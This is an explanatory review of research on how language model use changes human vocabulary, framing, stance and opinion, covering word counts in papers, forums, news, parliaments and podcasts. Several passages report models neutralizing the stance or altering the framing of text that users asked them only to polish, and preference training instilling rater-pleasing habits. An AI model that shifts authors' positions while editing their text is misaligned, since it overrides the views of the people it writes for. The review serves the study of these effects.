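# Evidence that language model use shifts human vocabulary, framings and opinions

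## Four things that can change: words, framings, opinions and meanings

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have looked for its effects on how people write, speak and think. Some count words in scientific papers. Others transcribe podcasts, or ask people for their opinions after they write an essay with an AI assistant. The results concern quite different things, though they tend to be reported under the single headline that AI is changing the way people talk. A rise in the use of "delve" is a change in vocabulary, which is much easier to establish than a change in people's opinions or in what they mean by a word such as "fair".

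A language model is a program that generates text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It writes a paragraph by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. This training alone produces a program that can plausibly continue any text. To make a chatbot, developers add a stage called preference training. Human raters, or programs that stand in for them, score alternative answers to the same request, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If raters tend to like courteous, balanced answers, the model will produce them even for users who don't want them. A phrase that the model overuses can turn up in the drafts of anyone who uses it.

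Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer product, said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion active users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimated that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026, with rates of 31.3% in the United States and 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates.

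In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) used spreadsheets published by OpenAI to show that writing fell from 34.1% of consumer messages in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026. OpenAI counts each prompt as one message and uses a language model to sort a million of them a month by topic. The "writing" category includes editing, personal correspondence, translation, summaries, arguments and fiction. Practical guidance, which includes how-to questions, health and fitness, is now the largest category, at 28.1%.

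The number of users has grown a great deal, so the falling share does not show that people write less with AI. The sample also leaves out company accounts, and office workers use these tools heavily for text. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace assistant M365 Copilot Chat, found that editing text alone made up almost a quarter of all usage. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025, quoted in National Review) reports that in about two-thirds of writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to modify text they had supplied. So a model's habits often enter a text that already had an author and a point of view.

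### One word, four changes

An imaginary town is arguing about water bills. Every household pays the same yearly fee, and the council proposes meters so that each would pay for what it uses. Much of the argument is about what "fair" means.

Suppose first that the council's clerks, who used to write "an even-handed procedure", start writing "a fair procedure". The word "fair" becomes more frequent in the minutes, but everyone's stated and private opinions about the meters stay the same, and everyone still applies the word to the same things. Word frequency is the easiest outcome to measure, since a computer can count words in millions of documents in an afternoon. It is also the least informative about people's views, because it can double while nothing else changes.

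Suppose a mother of five writes a letter to the local paper opposing meters and has an assistant polish it. If the printed letter says that meters are fair in some ways and unfair in others, and takes neither side, its stance (the position a text takes for or against a proposition) has changed from opposed to neutral. If the printed letter still opposes meters but replaces her argument about large families with a paragraph on installation costs, its stance is the same but its framing (the aspects, reasons or examples a text puts forward when it presents an issue) has changed. In both cases, the letter uses "fair" as often as her draft did and in the same sense, and she still opposes meters as much as before.

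In these studies, an opinion is the view a person reports when asked, separate from anything they have written. Another resident believes that a fair bill burdens poor households no more than rich ones. He asks a chatbot about meters, learns that the town's poorer households use far less water, and moves from 2 to 5 on a seven-point scale of support for the plan. Psychologists call this an attitude shift. His standard of fairness has not changed, and because he publishes nothing, researchers can detect the shift only by asking him.

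The last possibility is a change in the word itself. At the start, people in the town call a bill fair when it fits what a household can afford, and the pensioners' discount is their stock example. Twenty years later they call a bill fair when the same rule applies to everyone, and they think of the discount as a kindness. They still grant it. The same majority supports meters, the letters take the same positions for the same reasons, and "fair" is as common as before. What the word applies to has changed, which is semantic change. (Philosophers disagree about what fixes a word's meaning, a dispute that matters later, when the question is who controls it.)

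Semantic change can easily look like an attitude shift. If a survey asks residents in both years "Is the pensioners' discount fair?", the yes answers fall sharply, although just as many people want to keep the discount. The answers stay the same if the question is "Should the town keep the discount?" With moral words, this is a practical problem for anyone who designs a survey, because the question often contains the word whose meaning may have changed.

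Meaning also belongs to a community more than to any one speaker. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe a word as an index into a codebook, a table that speakers learn from one another and maintain together. The entries differ from person to person. They review research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of a common noun such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that the others shared their own. It would be surprising if "fair" had fewer. A community's meaning is then a distribution of uses, and evidence that fifty chatbot users apply a word differently would not show that the distribution has shifted.

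Xie and Alanwar argue that language models have joined the community that maintains the codebook. Their evidence is that words ChatGPT favours became more common in human speech, and that the models' concepts are less diverse than those of a human population. But people can use a word more often without changing what they mean by it, and the finding about diversity concerns models rather than people. The claim may well be right, but it needs evidence about what speakers apply their words to.

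Researchers often look for such evidence, and for changes in whole texts, with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a program assigns to a word or text. The numbers serve as coordinates, so each word or text is a point in space, and those with similar uses lie close together. For a single word, a researcher can compute one embedding of "fair" from the letters of 2015 and another from those of 2025, then measure the distance between them. For texts, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, embedded essays before and after revision and drew an arrow from the old point to the new one. A long arrow means that a lot changed, but someone has to read the texts to find out whether it was the conclusion, the examples or only the tone.

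### How a model's habits reach the record

A researcher who finds the word "fair" more often in the town's letters still has to work out why. A model may have written the letters. Residents who use a model may have adopted its words or ideas and now produce them unaided (uptake). Or people who have never used a chatbot may have picked up the wording from neighbours, colleagues and newspapers (onward spread).

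Machine-written text is enough to change a corpus (a body of texts collected for study) without changing a single person. Say that residents use "fair" in 5% of the letters they write themselves, and that a model uses it in 20% of the letters it drafts. Once the model drafts one letter in five, the word appears in

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

of all letters. The rate has risen by more than half, and every resident who picks up a pen writes exactly as before. In general, if *h* is the human rate, *m* the model's rate and *p* the share of machine-written texts, the rate in the corpus is (1 − *p*)*h* + *pm*. The researcher observes only the total. The same 8% would appear if nobody used a model and the whole town had grown fonder of the word. To learn anything about people, the researcher needs outside estimates of *p* and *m*, or else texts and speech in which a model had no hand.

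A value of one in five for *p* is realistic in some places. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis which found that language models had generated or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning venue. The same arithmetic applies to stance. If the letters a model drafts are more neutral than the ones people write, the letters page will become more neutral even though the town is as divided as before.

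Machine authorship and uptake can both occur within one class of students, or one document. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of students writing essays with ChatGPT, groups the writers by how much generated text they kept. Some relied mainly on an essay that ChatGPT produced from the assignment and rarely or never wrote anything of their own. Others wrote a draft, asked ChatGPT to rewrite it and pasted the result over the original. The group named Lead Authors kept little or no generated text, yet some of them used ChatGPT to explore alternative perspectives. If one of those students adopted an argument from it, that would be uptake of an idea, which a word count would probably miss, so a low share of machine-written text is poor evidence that a model had no influence.

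Uptake is easiest to see when people cannot use the model, as in unscripted talk or a questionnaire that follows a writing task. Onward spread is harder to show because the researcher must know that the speaker does not use a model, and few recordings or archives include that information.

### Before-and-after comparisons and randomized experiments

Most of the studies use one of two designs. One is the before-and-after comparison, in which researchers compare measurements from either side of a certain date, usually the release of ChatGPT. Better versions project the earlier trend forward and measure how far the later figures depart from it. This design covers what millions of people did in ordinary life, but other events in the same period could also explain a change. If "fair" became more common in the town's letters after 2022, the cause may be the chatbot, or it may be that a party campaigning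 on fairness won the council that year.

A randomized experiment deals with this by assigning people at random to use the assistant or not. The two groups will then be alike on average in age, education, prior opinion and everything that nobody thought to measure, so any later difference beyond what chance would produce must come from the assistant. But these experiments are artificial. Participants usually write one short text on a topic someone else chose, and a change measured ten minutes later may disappear within days.

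Random assignment supports causal claims only about the groups it creates. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, randomly assigning 45 to write alone and 55 to have access to a language model, which they could use however they liked. Of those 55, 28 used it lightly or refused to let it generate the essay, and the rest relied on it extensively. The headline result, an increase of nearly 70% in essays that stayed neutral on the question, concerns extensive use, which participants chose themselves. People with no firm view about money may be both more likely to write a neutral essay and more willing to let a model write it for them. The model may still have caused the whole difference, but random assignment does not guarantee that it did.

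Researchers convert results into effect sizes to compare experiments that use different questions and scales. The most common effect size is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers scatter around their group's average. If support for water meters averages 4.3 on the seven-point scale among people who wrote with an assistant and 4.0 among people who wrote alone, with a standard deviation of 1.5, then *d* is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2. By Cohen's rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

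Suppose, more concretely, that we draw one person at random from each group. If the answers follow a bell curve, then at *d* = 0.2 the person who had the assistant will be the more supportive one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect. At *d* = 0.8 the figure is 71%. A small *d* can still matter when the assistant has a billion users, provided that the effect lasts and pushes them the same way. *d* doesn't measure how certain an effect is. A trial with fifty participants can produce a *d* of 0.5 by luck, while one with fifty thousand can precisely measure an effect too small to matter. *d* also depends on how much people's answers vary. The same 0.3-point difference would give a *d* of 0.5 among townspeople who already nearly agreed, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

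## Word counts in papers, news and web pages

Researchers have searched for traces of language models most intensively in biomedical abstracts. More than a million appear each year, all dated, with the same purpose and roughly the same length. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) analyzed 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024, taken from PubMed, the standard index of biomedical research. They adapted the method used to estimate excess mortality during the COVID pandemic, which compares a year's deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They compared how often each word appeared in a year with the frequency expected from earlier years, and called the surplus excess vocabulary.

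### The excess-vocabulary method

The calculation starts with the share of a year's abstracts that contain a given word at least once. If "pivotal" appeared in 0.7% of abstracts in 2021 and 0.8% in 2022 (invented figures), extending that trend by two years gives an expected frequency, *q*, of 1% for 2024. Kobak and colleagues leave 2023 out of the projection because models may already have affected it. If a word was becoming rarer before 2023, they use its 2022 frequency as *q* instead of projecting a further decline, which keeps *q* higher and the result cautious.

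If the observed frequency, *p*, is 11%, then 110 of every 1,000 abstracts contain "pivotal", instead of the 10 expected from the trend. The gap, *p* − *q*, is 10 percentage points. If nothing else made the word more common, a model must have processed at least 10% of the abstracts.

The formula for the town's letters shows why this is a minimum. With *s* for the share of abstracts that a model processed, *m* for the share of those that contain the word and *q* as the human rate, it becomes

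*p* = (1 − *s*)*q* + *sm*, and therefore *s* = (*p* − *q*) / (*m* − *q*).

Nobody can determine *m* from the published abstracts, but it can't be more than 100%, so the denominator is at most 1 and *s* is at least *p* − *q*. If a model put "pivotal" into every abstract it processed, it would need to have processed about 10% of all abstracts to produce the observed figure. If it used the word in only 21% of the abstracts it processed, it would need to have processed half of all abstracts.

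In 2024, "delves" appeared at 28 times its expected frequency and "underscores" at almost 14 times. Ratios highlight rare words, while increases in common words are easier to see in the difference between actual and expected frequency. By that measure, "potential" was 5.2 percentage points above its expected frequency and "crucial" was 3.7 points above.

Scientific vocabulary also changes for reasons other than chatbots, so the authors ran the same analysis on every year from 2013. "Ebola" reached about ten times its expected frequency in 2015 and "zika" forty times in 2017, though no word before the pandemic exceeded its trend by more than one percentage point. The number of excess words peaked at 190 a year during the pandemic and reached 454 in 2024. The authors also sorted all 900 excess words into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate", without seeing which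 year each came from. Nearly all the pandemic's excess words were content words, whereas nearly all of those from 2024 were style words, two-thirds of them verbs. A new research topic can explain a rise in content words such as "remdesivir", but probably not a rise in style words such as "showcasing".

A model may use "crucial" in one abstract and "delves" in another, so counting abstracts that contain any word from a set gives a higher minimum estimate of model use than counting those that contain one particular word. A set of 291 rare style words produced a gap of 13.6 points, and a separate set of ten common ones, including "across", "comprehensive" and "insights", produced a gap of 13.4 points. The main result averages the two and estimates that a model processed at least 13.5% of PubMed abstracts in 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year. The same calculation with four words for COVID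 gives 6.9% in 2021, when that literature peaked.

The estimated minimum share of papers written with a model's help was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia, 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41% for Chinese papers on computation. Kobak and colleagues point out that native English speakers may use models just as often but be better at noticing and deleting the words that models overuse.

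### From a minimum to an estimate

Anyone who knew *m* could calculate *s*. Liang and colleagues try to measure *m* in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025). In a mixture estimate such as theirs, researchers have a model generate text of the relevant kind and count the words in it. They also count the words in papers written by people, usually from before ChatGPT, and work out which blend of the two best reproduces the word frequencies in new papers. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak compare methods in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), and give Liang and colleagues' estimate for September 2024 as 23% of computer science abstracts on the preprint server arXiv and 9% of abstracts in the Nature group of journals.

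The estimate depends on the researchers' guess about how scientists use the model. A prompt that asks for a whole new abstract will produce more marker words than one that asks for a grammar check. In the "pivotal" example, raising *m* from 21% to 41% cuts the estimate of *s* from 50% to 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two mixture estimates for computer science abstracts from early 2024 were 18% and 35%.

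Their own method sets *m* at 100%, which gives *s* ≥ (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*). The single word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33%, so the minimum share is 17/67, or 25%. The method uses a set of marker words chosen so that almost every text a model has processed contains at least one, which should bring the minimum close to the true share. In simulated data, where the true share was known, the estimate came within two percentage points of it.

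In 2022, 17% of full biomedical papers contained none of a fixed set of 251 marker words. By 2025, that share had fallen to 5%. If it would otherwise have stayed at 17%, language models processed about 71% of the papers that would have had no marker word (12 of the 17 percentage points). If they processed other papers equally often, the estimate for all papers is also 71%. Allowing for the earlier trend lowers it to 68%.

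With the set of words that gives the highest reliable minimum, the estimated share of full papers that a model touched is 77% for 2025 and 89% for December alone. For abstracts, the estimate is 31% for 2024 and 53% for 2025. The 2024 figure is more than twice the 13.5% that the older method found for PubMed. A paper counts if a model touched any part of it, so the 89% includes papers in which a model polished only one paragraph. Among random 255-word passages from December 2025, 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections showed signs of a model.

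These high figures are sensitive to any change in how people write unaided, because they depend on the small share of papers without marker words. If human authors had picked up enough of these words without models to bring that share down from 17% to 10%, the observed 5% would imply that models processed half of the papers instead of 71%. The assumption of equal use is also doubtful, because authors in countries where marker words used to be rare now seem to use models most, which pushes the pooled estimate up. On the other hand, a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley found that over 70% of respondents used a model for help with writing, and people may under-report. It seems safe to say that models processed most papers by the end of 2025, but the uncertainty in the 89% estimate is larger than its statistical error of three points.

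The results by country also make it harder to describe the change as machine vocabulary displacing human vocabulary. In 2022, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one word from the fixed set, compared with 79% of papers from elsewhere. In 2025 the figures were 96% and 95%. Many marker words, such as "invaluable", are less common words that fluent academic writers use, and authors who write English as a second language now publish texts containing them about as often as other authors do.

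### How much of the vocabulary moved

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) started from the 20,000 most common English words, because a study that starts from a list of suspicious words cannot show how much of the language stayed the same. They grouped the words into 14,484 lemmas (a lemma gathers the forms of a word, so "delve" and "delved" count as one). They then tracked each lemma through 2.5 million full papers in five fields from 2015 to 2025 and tested whether its trend changed in 2022.

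The frequency of 796 lemmas, including "establish" and "underscore", turned upward and stayed up. Another 199 declined, among them "good", "happen", "show" and "kind", plain words that editing tends to replace. A further 71, including "delve", rose and then dropped. Vocabulary changed most in computer science and least in mathematics. In the computer science, mathematics and physics papers compared, the frequency of twenty surging words rose between 2015 and 2025 by 128% in abstracts and by 131% in the body.

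Bekkerman and colleagues tested 14,484 lemmas and found that 1,066 of them, about 7%, changed. They call the affected vocabulary negligible because their papers contain tens of millions of unique words, but that is the wrong comparison, since most of those words cannot be everyday vocabulary and only the 14,484 lemmas were tested. A better argument for their conclusion is that lexical diversity, the proportion of different words in a stretch of 50, showed no significant break in any field. This evidence is still limited, because only three of the eleven annual observations come after 2022, and in mathematics and physics the change narrowly missed the strict threshold they had set.

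Monthly figures give a test more to work with. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, used 638,937 preprint abstracts in artificial intelligence, quantitative biology, statistics and medicine, up to April 2026. Their method is an interrupted time series, a standard way to analyse before-and-after data. They fit the monthly frequency *y* of a word with

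*y* = *a* + *bt* + *cI* + *dT*,

where *t* counts the months from the start, *I* switches from 0 to 1 in November 2022 and *T* counts the months since then. The old trend is *b*, any sudden jump is *c*, and *d* measures how much steeper or flatter the line became. To compare different words, the authors convert *d* to a yearly figure and divide it by the word's standard deviation before ChatGPT.

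In artificial intelligence abstracts, the use of "across" moved another 6.1 standard deviations away from its earlier trend each year, compared with between 3.1 and 3.9 in the other three groups. The use of "align" and "while" also accelerated in all four groups. "Delve" shows no significant change of slope because its use rose sharply and then fell, so it had no steady new trend. Average word length grew faster in all four groups. Hedging terms declined relative to their earlier trend in three groups but rose in medicine, so there was no general move toward bolder claims.

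The researchers refitted some of the models with false starting dates in January of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. The real date produced the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons, but the false dates often produced changes in the same direction. For "across", the score was 3.0 with a break in 2018 and 4.8 with one in 2021, which they take as a sign that use of the word was changing before ChatGPT existed. They don't attribute the acceleration to language models alone, because translation software and editorial fashion changed over the same years.

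### Forums, newspapers and the open web

Scientists have unusual incentives to polish their English, so it matters whether the same words became more common elsewhere. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, searched for 56 marker words from the earlier research in 3.8 million answers on 170 Stack Exchange sites, where people ask and answer questions on subjects from programming to parenting. From the second quarter of 2023, the share of answers containing these words was about 14% above trend. To estimate how much ordinary words might drift, Liu built 1,000 comparison lists of equally frequent words. The largest rise for any of these lists was about 7%.

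The increase varied widely between sites. Liu ranked them by the share of answers from before ChatGPT's release that someone had revised within 30 days. Marker words rose about 29% relative to comparison words on the third of sites with the fewest revised answers, but did not rise on the third with the most. This difference was even larger among answers that nobody ever edited, so it was not simply due to editors removing the words. Most revisions came from the answer's own author, and people who habitually return to their answers may have less use for generated ones. Liu had not planned this analysis, which came out of a screen of 15 site traits, and had no data on who used a model.

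Liu's results also show limits of the method. "Delve" did not rise on Stack Exchange, where the increase came from words such as "ensure", "essential" and "furthermore", so a word list that works for scientific papers may miss part of the change elsewhere. When Liu identified excess words from the data, as Kobak and colleagues had, the lists included "oxygen", "marriage" and "egypt", because the topics people ask about on a network of small sites change faster than their style. The excess-vocabulary method needs a very large body of text whose topics change slowly.

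Other languages had no ready-made list of marker words, so Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, made one for each. Juzek took the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini continue them, and compared the opening of each continuation with what the journalist had written. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 continuations, while the journalists used it in 16. The counts for "additionally" were 421 and zero.

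Juzek then took the twenty most overused words in each language and compared their frequency in news from 2020–2021 and from 2023–2024. Their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while that of words the model and the journalists used equally often fell by 4.5%. In English, the overused words rose by 25.5%, much less than in scientific English. They became more common in 26 languages, most of all in Romanian (up 88.9%), and less common in eight, including Persian (down 33.2%) and Japanese (down 29.9%).

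Swings of that size in both directions suggest that something besides chatbots is affecting the counts. The collection contains shuffled sentences with no record of which outlet published them, so a newspaper joining or leaving it could change the figures. The average increase also shrinks to 9.9% if the list for each language has fifty words instead of twenty. An average increase is believable, but the figure for any single language is not very reliable.

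Pew Research Center's chart page *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* covers 490,000 English web pages from the Common Crawl archive. Pew counted a list of words typical of AI, including "crucial", "key", "landscape" and "tapestry", and two punctuation habits.

| Six months from | AI-typical words per 10,000 | Em dashes per 10,000 | Oxford commas per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 11.9 | 5.8 | 34.0 |
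| July 2023 | 21.4 | 4.2 | 42.6 |
| January 2024 | 25.7 | 5.3 | 46.3 |
| July 2024 | 23.6 | 4.6 | 44.1 |
| January 2025 | 24.8 | 6.3 | 48.4 |
| July 2025 | 28.2 | 8.6 | 51.1 |
| January 2026 | 26.0 | 11.2 | 55.5 |

Use of the vocabulary more than doubled, but most of the increase came within 2023, and the rate has stayed between about 24 and 28 since the start of 2024. Em dashes more than doubled after the second half of 2024. All the pages date from after ChatGPT's release, so there is no earlier trend to project and *q* can't be calculated. The near-doubling in 2023 could partly reflect a change in the kinds of page the archive collected, such as more marketing copy, which often used "key", "essential" and "valuable" long before chatbots.

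### Why models overuse these words

When continuing journalists' sentences, GPT-4.1-mini used "emphasize" more than 300 times as often as the journalists did. A model that had only learned to continue text should write roughly as they would. The instruction to act as a helpful assistant is not the main cause, because when Juzek removed that instruction, the ranking of overused English words stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order). Varying the randomness of the model's output also made little difference.

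Juzek, drawing on earlier work with Ward and others, points to preference training as the source of the marker words. Raters who compare two answers may respond to more than accuracy. For example, one correct answer to a question about vaccines might say that a trial "shows" something, while another says that it "underscores" a "crucial" point. If raters choose the second answer even slightly more often, many thousands of such choices will teach the model to prefer those words, even if nobody asked for them. On this account, the marker words are the ones that sound helpful, safe or sophisticated to raters.

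The lists from different languages fit this explanation. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" in 20, and adjectives meaning "innovative" in 18. A preference that a model learned from feedback on English answers could carry over to words with similar meanings in Finnish or Ukrainian. But Juzek names other possible causes, such as the predominance of English in the original training text.

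Models from different companies also have different habits. The English ranking for Anthropic's Claude Haiku correlates at 0.85 with that of GPT-4.1-mini, while the ranking for Google's Gemini correlates at only 0.46. Different raters or different training text could explain this. These results make preference training a plausible explanation but don't test it directly, because every model compared was a finished chatbot. Isolating the effect of preference training requires comparing the same model before and after that stage.

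### Why "delve" declined

"Delve" was almost absent from the papers that Bekkerman and colleagues studied until 2023. It peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, as did "realm", "endeavor" and "intricate". Authors may have deleted "delve" from models' drafts out of embarrassment after newspapers and social media made it famous as a sign of ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta (2025), whose work Hubarava and Ineichen cite, interpret the decline as people and models adapting to each other. The pattern across words supports this interpretation, because the well-known markers fell but "across" and "while", which few authors would have seen as signs of ChatGPT, kept rising.

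The other possible explanation is that the models changed, since developers can retrain them and presumably knew these words were being mocked. Juzek found that the words GPT-4.1-mini overused in news sentences were largely those that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much earlier model, also overused, with a correlation of 0.92. The general pattern of overuse in OpenAI's models therefore did not change over that period. But the correlation covers more than a thousand words, and a few could drop out without noticeably lowering it. Bekkerman and colleagues regard the decline as consistent with both explanations. Separating them would require the drafts that authors received from the models as well as the papers they published.

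While "delve" declined, Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate of language model use in abstracts rose from 31% to 53%, so a researcher who tracked only that word would have concluded that use was falling. People who never use a chatbot may also be embarrassed to write "delve". If an author who always liked the word now avoids it for that reason, language models have changed that author's vocabulary, and the change lowers the count.

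### Machine text or human uptake

Every estimate of model use described here depends on *q*, the projection of how people would have written without models. If people have started using the marker words more often themselves, the calculation wrongly attributes that increase to models. For example, "pivotal" would appear in 11% of abstracts if models processed a quarter of them and used the word in 41% of those, while people used it in 1% of the rest. It would also appear in 11% if models processed only an eighth of abstracts, with the same 41% rate, and people used it in 6.7% of the rest.

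Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate direct use from uptake, and suppose that uptake is much smaller and slower. This assumption is reasonable for 2023 and 2024. Hundreds of style words rose within about a year, which is fast for a change of habit among people who write a few papers a year, and surveys show that a large share of researchers use models for their manuscripts. The assumption becomes harder to defend as authors spend more time reading model-assisted prose. Holzwarth and colleagues concede that projecting the 2018–2022 trend becomes less reliable each year, and that they do not know whether imitation or avoidance of the marker words has the stronger effect.

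Liu identified 9,573 people who posted regularly on Stack Exchange both before and after ChatGPT's release. The share of their answers with a marker word rose more on sites with more programming questions, so newcomers cannot be responsible for the whole increase. But the data can't show whether a regular who wrote "ensure" in 2023 pasted the sentence, revised a generated draft, or picked up the word from reading other answers, because the posted text is the same in all three cases. Researchers who want to measure uptake have therefore turned to unscripted speech.

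## Recordings of talks and podcasts

Podcast guests answering an unexpected question don't have time to get their wording from ChatGPT. If they say "delve" more often than guests did in 2021, speakers' own vocabulary has changed, whether or not language models are the cause.

Recordings are evidence of a speaker's own word choices only if the talk is unscripted. A speech read from a page is a written text, and a language model may have written it. Bill Oliver, a member of New Brunswick's legislative assembly, seems to have read a stray piece of chatbot text into the record, according to Ars Technica's *Canadian legislator reads out apparent LLM response in floor speech* (2026).

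### Parliaments and conference talks

Parliaments keep good records of speech, but much of it comes from prepared texts. Gillham (2026), in *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record*, ran an AI detector on 21,388 remarks from the floor of the US Congress. It classed 8.4% of them as likely AI in 2025 and 12.2% in 2026, up to mid-August. Gillham founded Originality.ai, the company behind the detector, which is a reason for some caution about these figures.

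*how does congressmember use ai*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts marker words over about ten years and finds a rise mostly in the House of Representatives. The words seemed most common in the Extensions of Remarks and in one-minute speeches, which members often use to honour a retiree or a local artist. Members of both parties praised quite different people for their "unwavering" commitment. These texts are short and low-stakes, and an aide could easily draft them with a chatbot. The count fell somewhat in 2025, perhaps because newer models had stopped using some of the words on the list.

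Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, avoided transcribed speech and instead used written statements from the UK Parliament and motions from the Swedish Parliament. They point out that speakers may recite a generated manuscript, and that it is hard to make a model imitate spontaneous talk well enough to train a detector. They trained a classifier on texts from 2014–2020 and on versions that Google's and OpenAI's models wrote from summaries of those texts. It flagged 0.1% of whole British texts in 2021 and 2.1% in early 2026. The Swedish share rose from almost zero in the 2021–22 session to 6.5% in 2025–26. None of the texts disclosed using a model.

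The share of British texts with at least one suspicious paragraph reached 15.5% in 2026. But it had already risen from 2.4% to 3.5% between 2021 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released, so some of the later increase may be ordinary change in official prose.

Academic talks have the same problem, because researchers presenting a paper are likely to repeat its wording, including any that came from a model. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared more than 30,000 papers with 1,000 presentations from machine learning conferences and found that "significant" became more common in both.

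### Finding unscripted talk

Roughly a year after ChatGPT came out, Hiromu Yakura of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin noticed a personal tendency to say "delve" more, Yakura told Scientific American. The study that followed, *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), is the largest on speech. The 2025 version covered 740,249 hours of recordings from 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes. A 2026 revision relies mainly on a new collection of podcasts, with 737,083 hours from 824,634 episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. The revision uses the YouTube talks, which are mostly prepared, as a supporting check.

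The researchers kept an episode only if a ten-minute slice from its middle contained at least two speakers and four exchanges. Because a scripted interview could pass this test, three assistants who did not know the study's purpose listened to clips from 399 episodes and rated how spontaneous they sounded, based only on fillers, repetitions, hesitations and slips. A clip counted as spontaneous if it had five or more of these in 30 seconds. The researchers trained a program on the ratings and used it to discard episodes that sounded scripted.

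They also transcribed every recording with the same software. YouTube's own transcripts show a rise in "um" from May 2020, which probably reflects a new transcription program rather than a change in how people spoke.

### Choosing the words

To find the words ChatGPT prefers, Yakura and colleagues took scientific abstracts written before its release and had three OpenAI models polish, improve or clarify them. They then compared the share of edited abstracts containing a word, *g*, with the share of originals containing it, *h*. Each word's GPT score is

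ln[*g* / (1 − *g*)] − ln[*h* / (1 − *h*)].

A word scores 0 if it is equally common before and after editing, and about 4 if it appears in 1% of the originals and 36% of the edited versions. "Delve" scored highest, at more than 4, while "underscore", "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" scored above 2.5. The main analysis uses the 36 words in the top 1% of scores.

### How a synthetic control works

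Yakura and colleagues used the synthetic control method to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. Economists developed the method to study one-off events, such as a tobacco law in California. They construct a weighted average of several other states that matches California's cigarette sales before the law, then check whether California's sales diverge from that average afterwards.

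For words, the procedure started with candidates that the models neither favour nor avoid. The researchers removed the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because someone who starts saying "delve" may say "explore" less. From the rest, they kept the 100 whose frequency had moved most like that of "delve" over the six years before the release. A program then assigned these words non-negative weights that add up to one, so that their weighted average followed "delve" as closely as possible over those years.

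The blend for science and technology podcasts is 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", with six other words making up the rest. The words' meanings play no part in the calculation, which relies on the blend having tracked "delve" for six years. If "delve" rises above the blend after November 2022, the gap is the estimated effect of the release.

| Type of podcast | "Delve" against its control, 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
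|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| All categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Only science and technology podcasts show a clear rise. The interval for business just touches zero, and the one for education includes zero, although the 2025 version reported a significant increase there. For podcasts in general, the data are compatible with no increase. This result is narrower than the paper's phrase "at a population scale" suggests.

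To test whether chance could have produced the gap in science and technology, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favoured that word instead. "Delve" diverged from its control more than any of them did, relative to how well each control had fitted before the release. If "delve" were no different from the others, it would rank first out of 101 about 1% of the time.

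Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours, 28 accelerated relative to their controls after its release, 13 of them clearly. Their use grew on average about 7% a year faster than before, or 6% excluding "delve". Words that ChatGPT avoids did not decline. "Comprehend" rose significantly in the academic talks but stayed as close to its control as before in podcasts, a difference that prepared texts would produce.

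### The later fall of "delve"

By the winter of 2025–26, podcasters in every category said "delve" less than the control predicts. The models' use of the word had also fallen. When Yakura and colleagues had successive models edit preprint abstracts, GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the odds of "delve" appearing about 380-fold, GPT-4 Turbo 100-fold and GPT-4o 40-fold, while GPT-5 lowered them to 0.7 times the human level. This partly explains the word's decline in scientific papers, since drafts from newer models rarely contain it.

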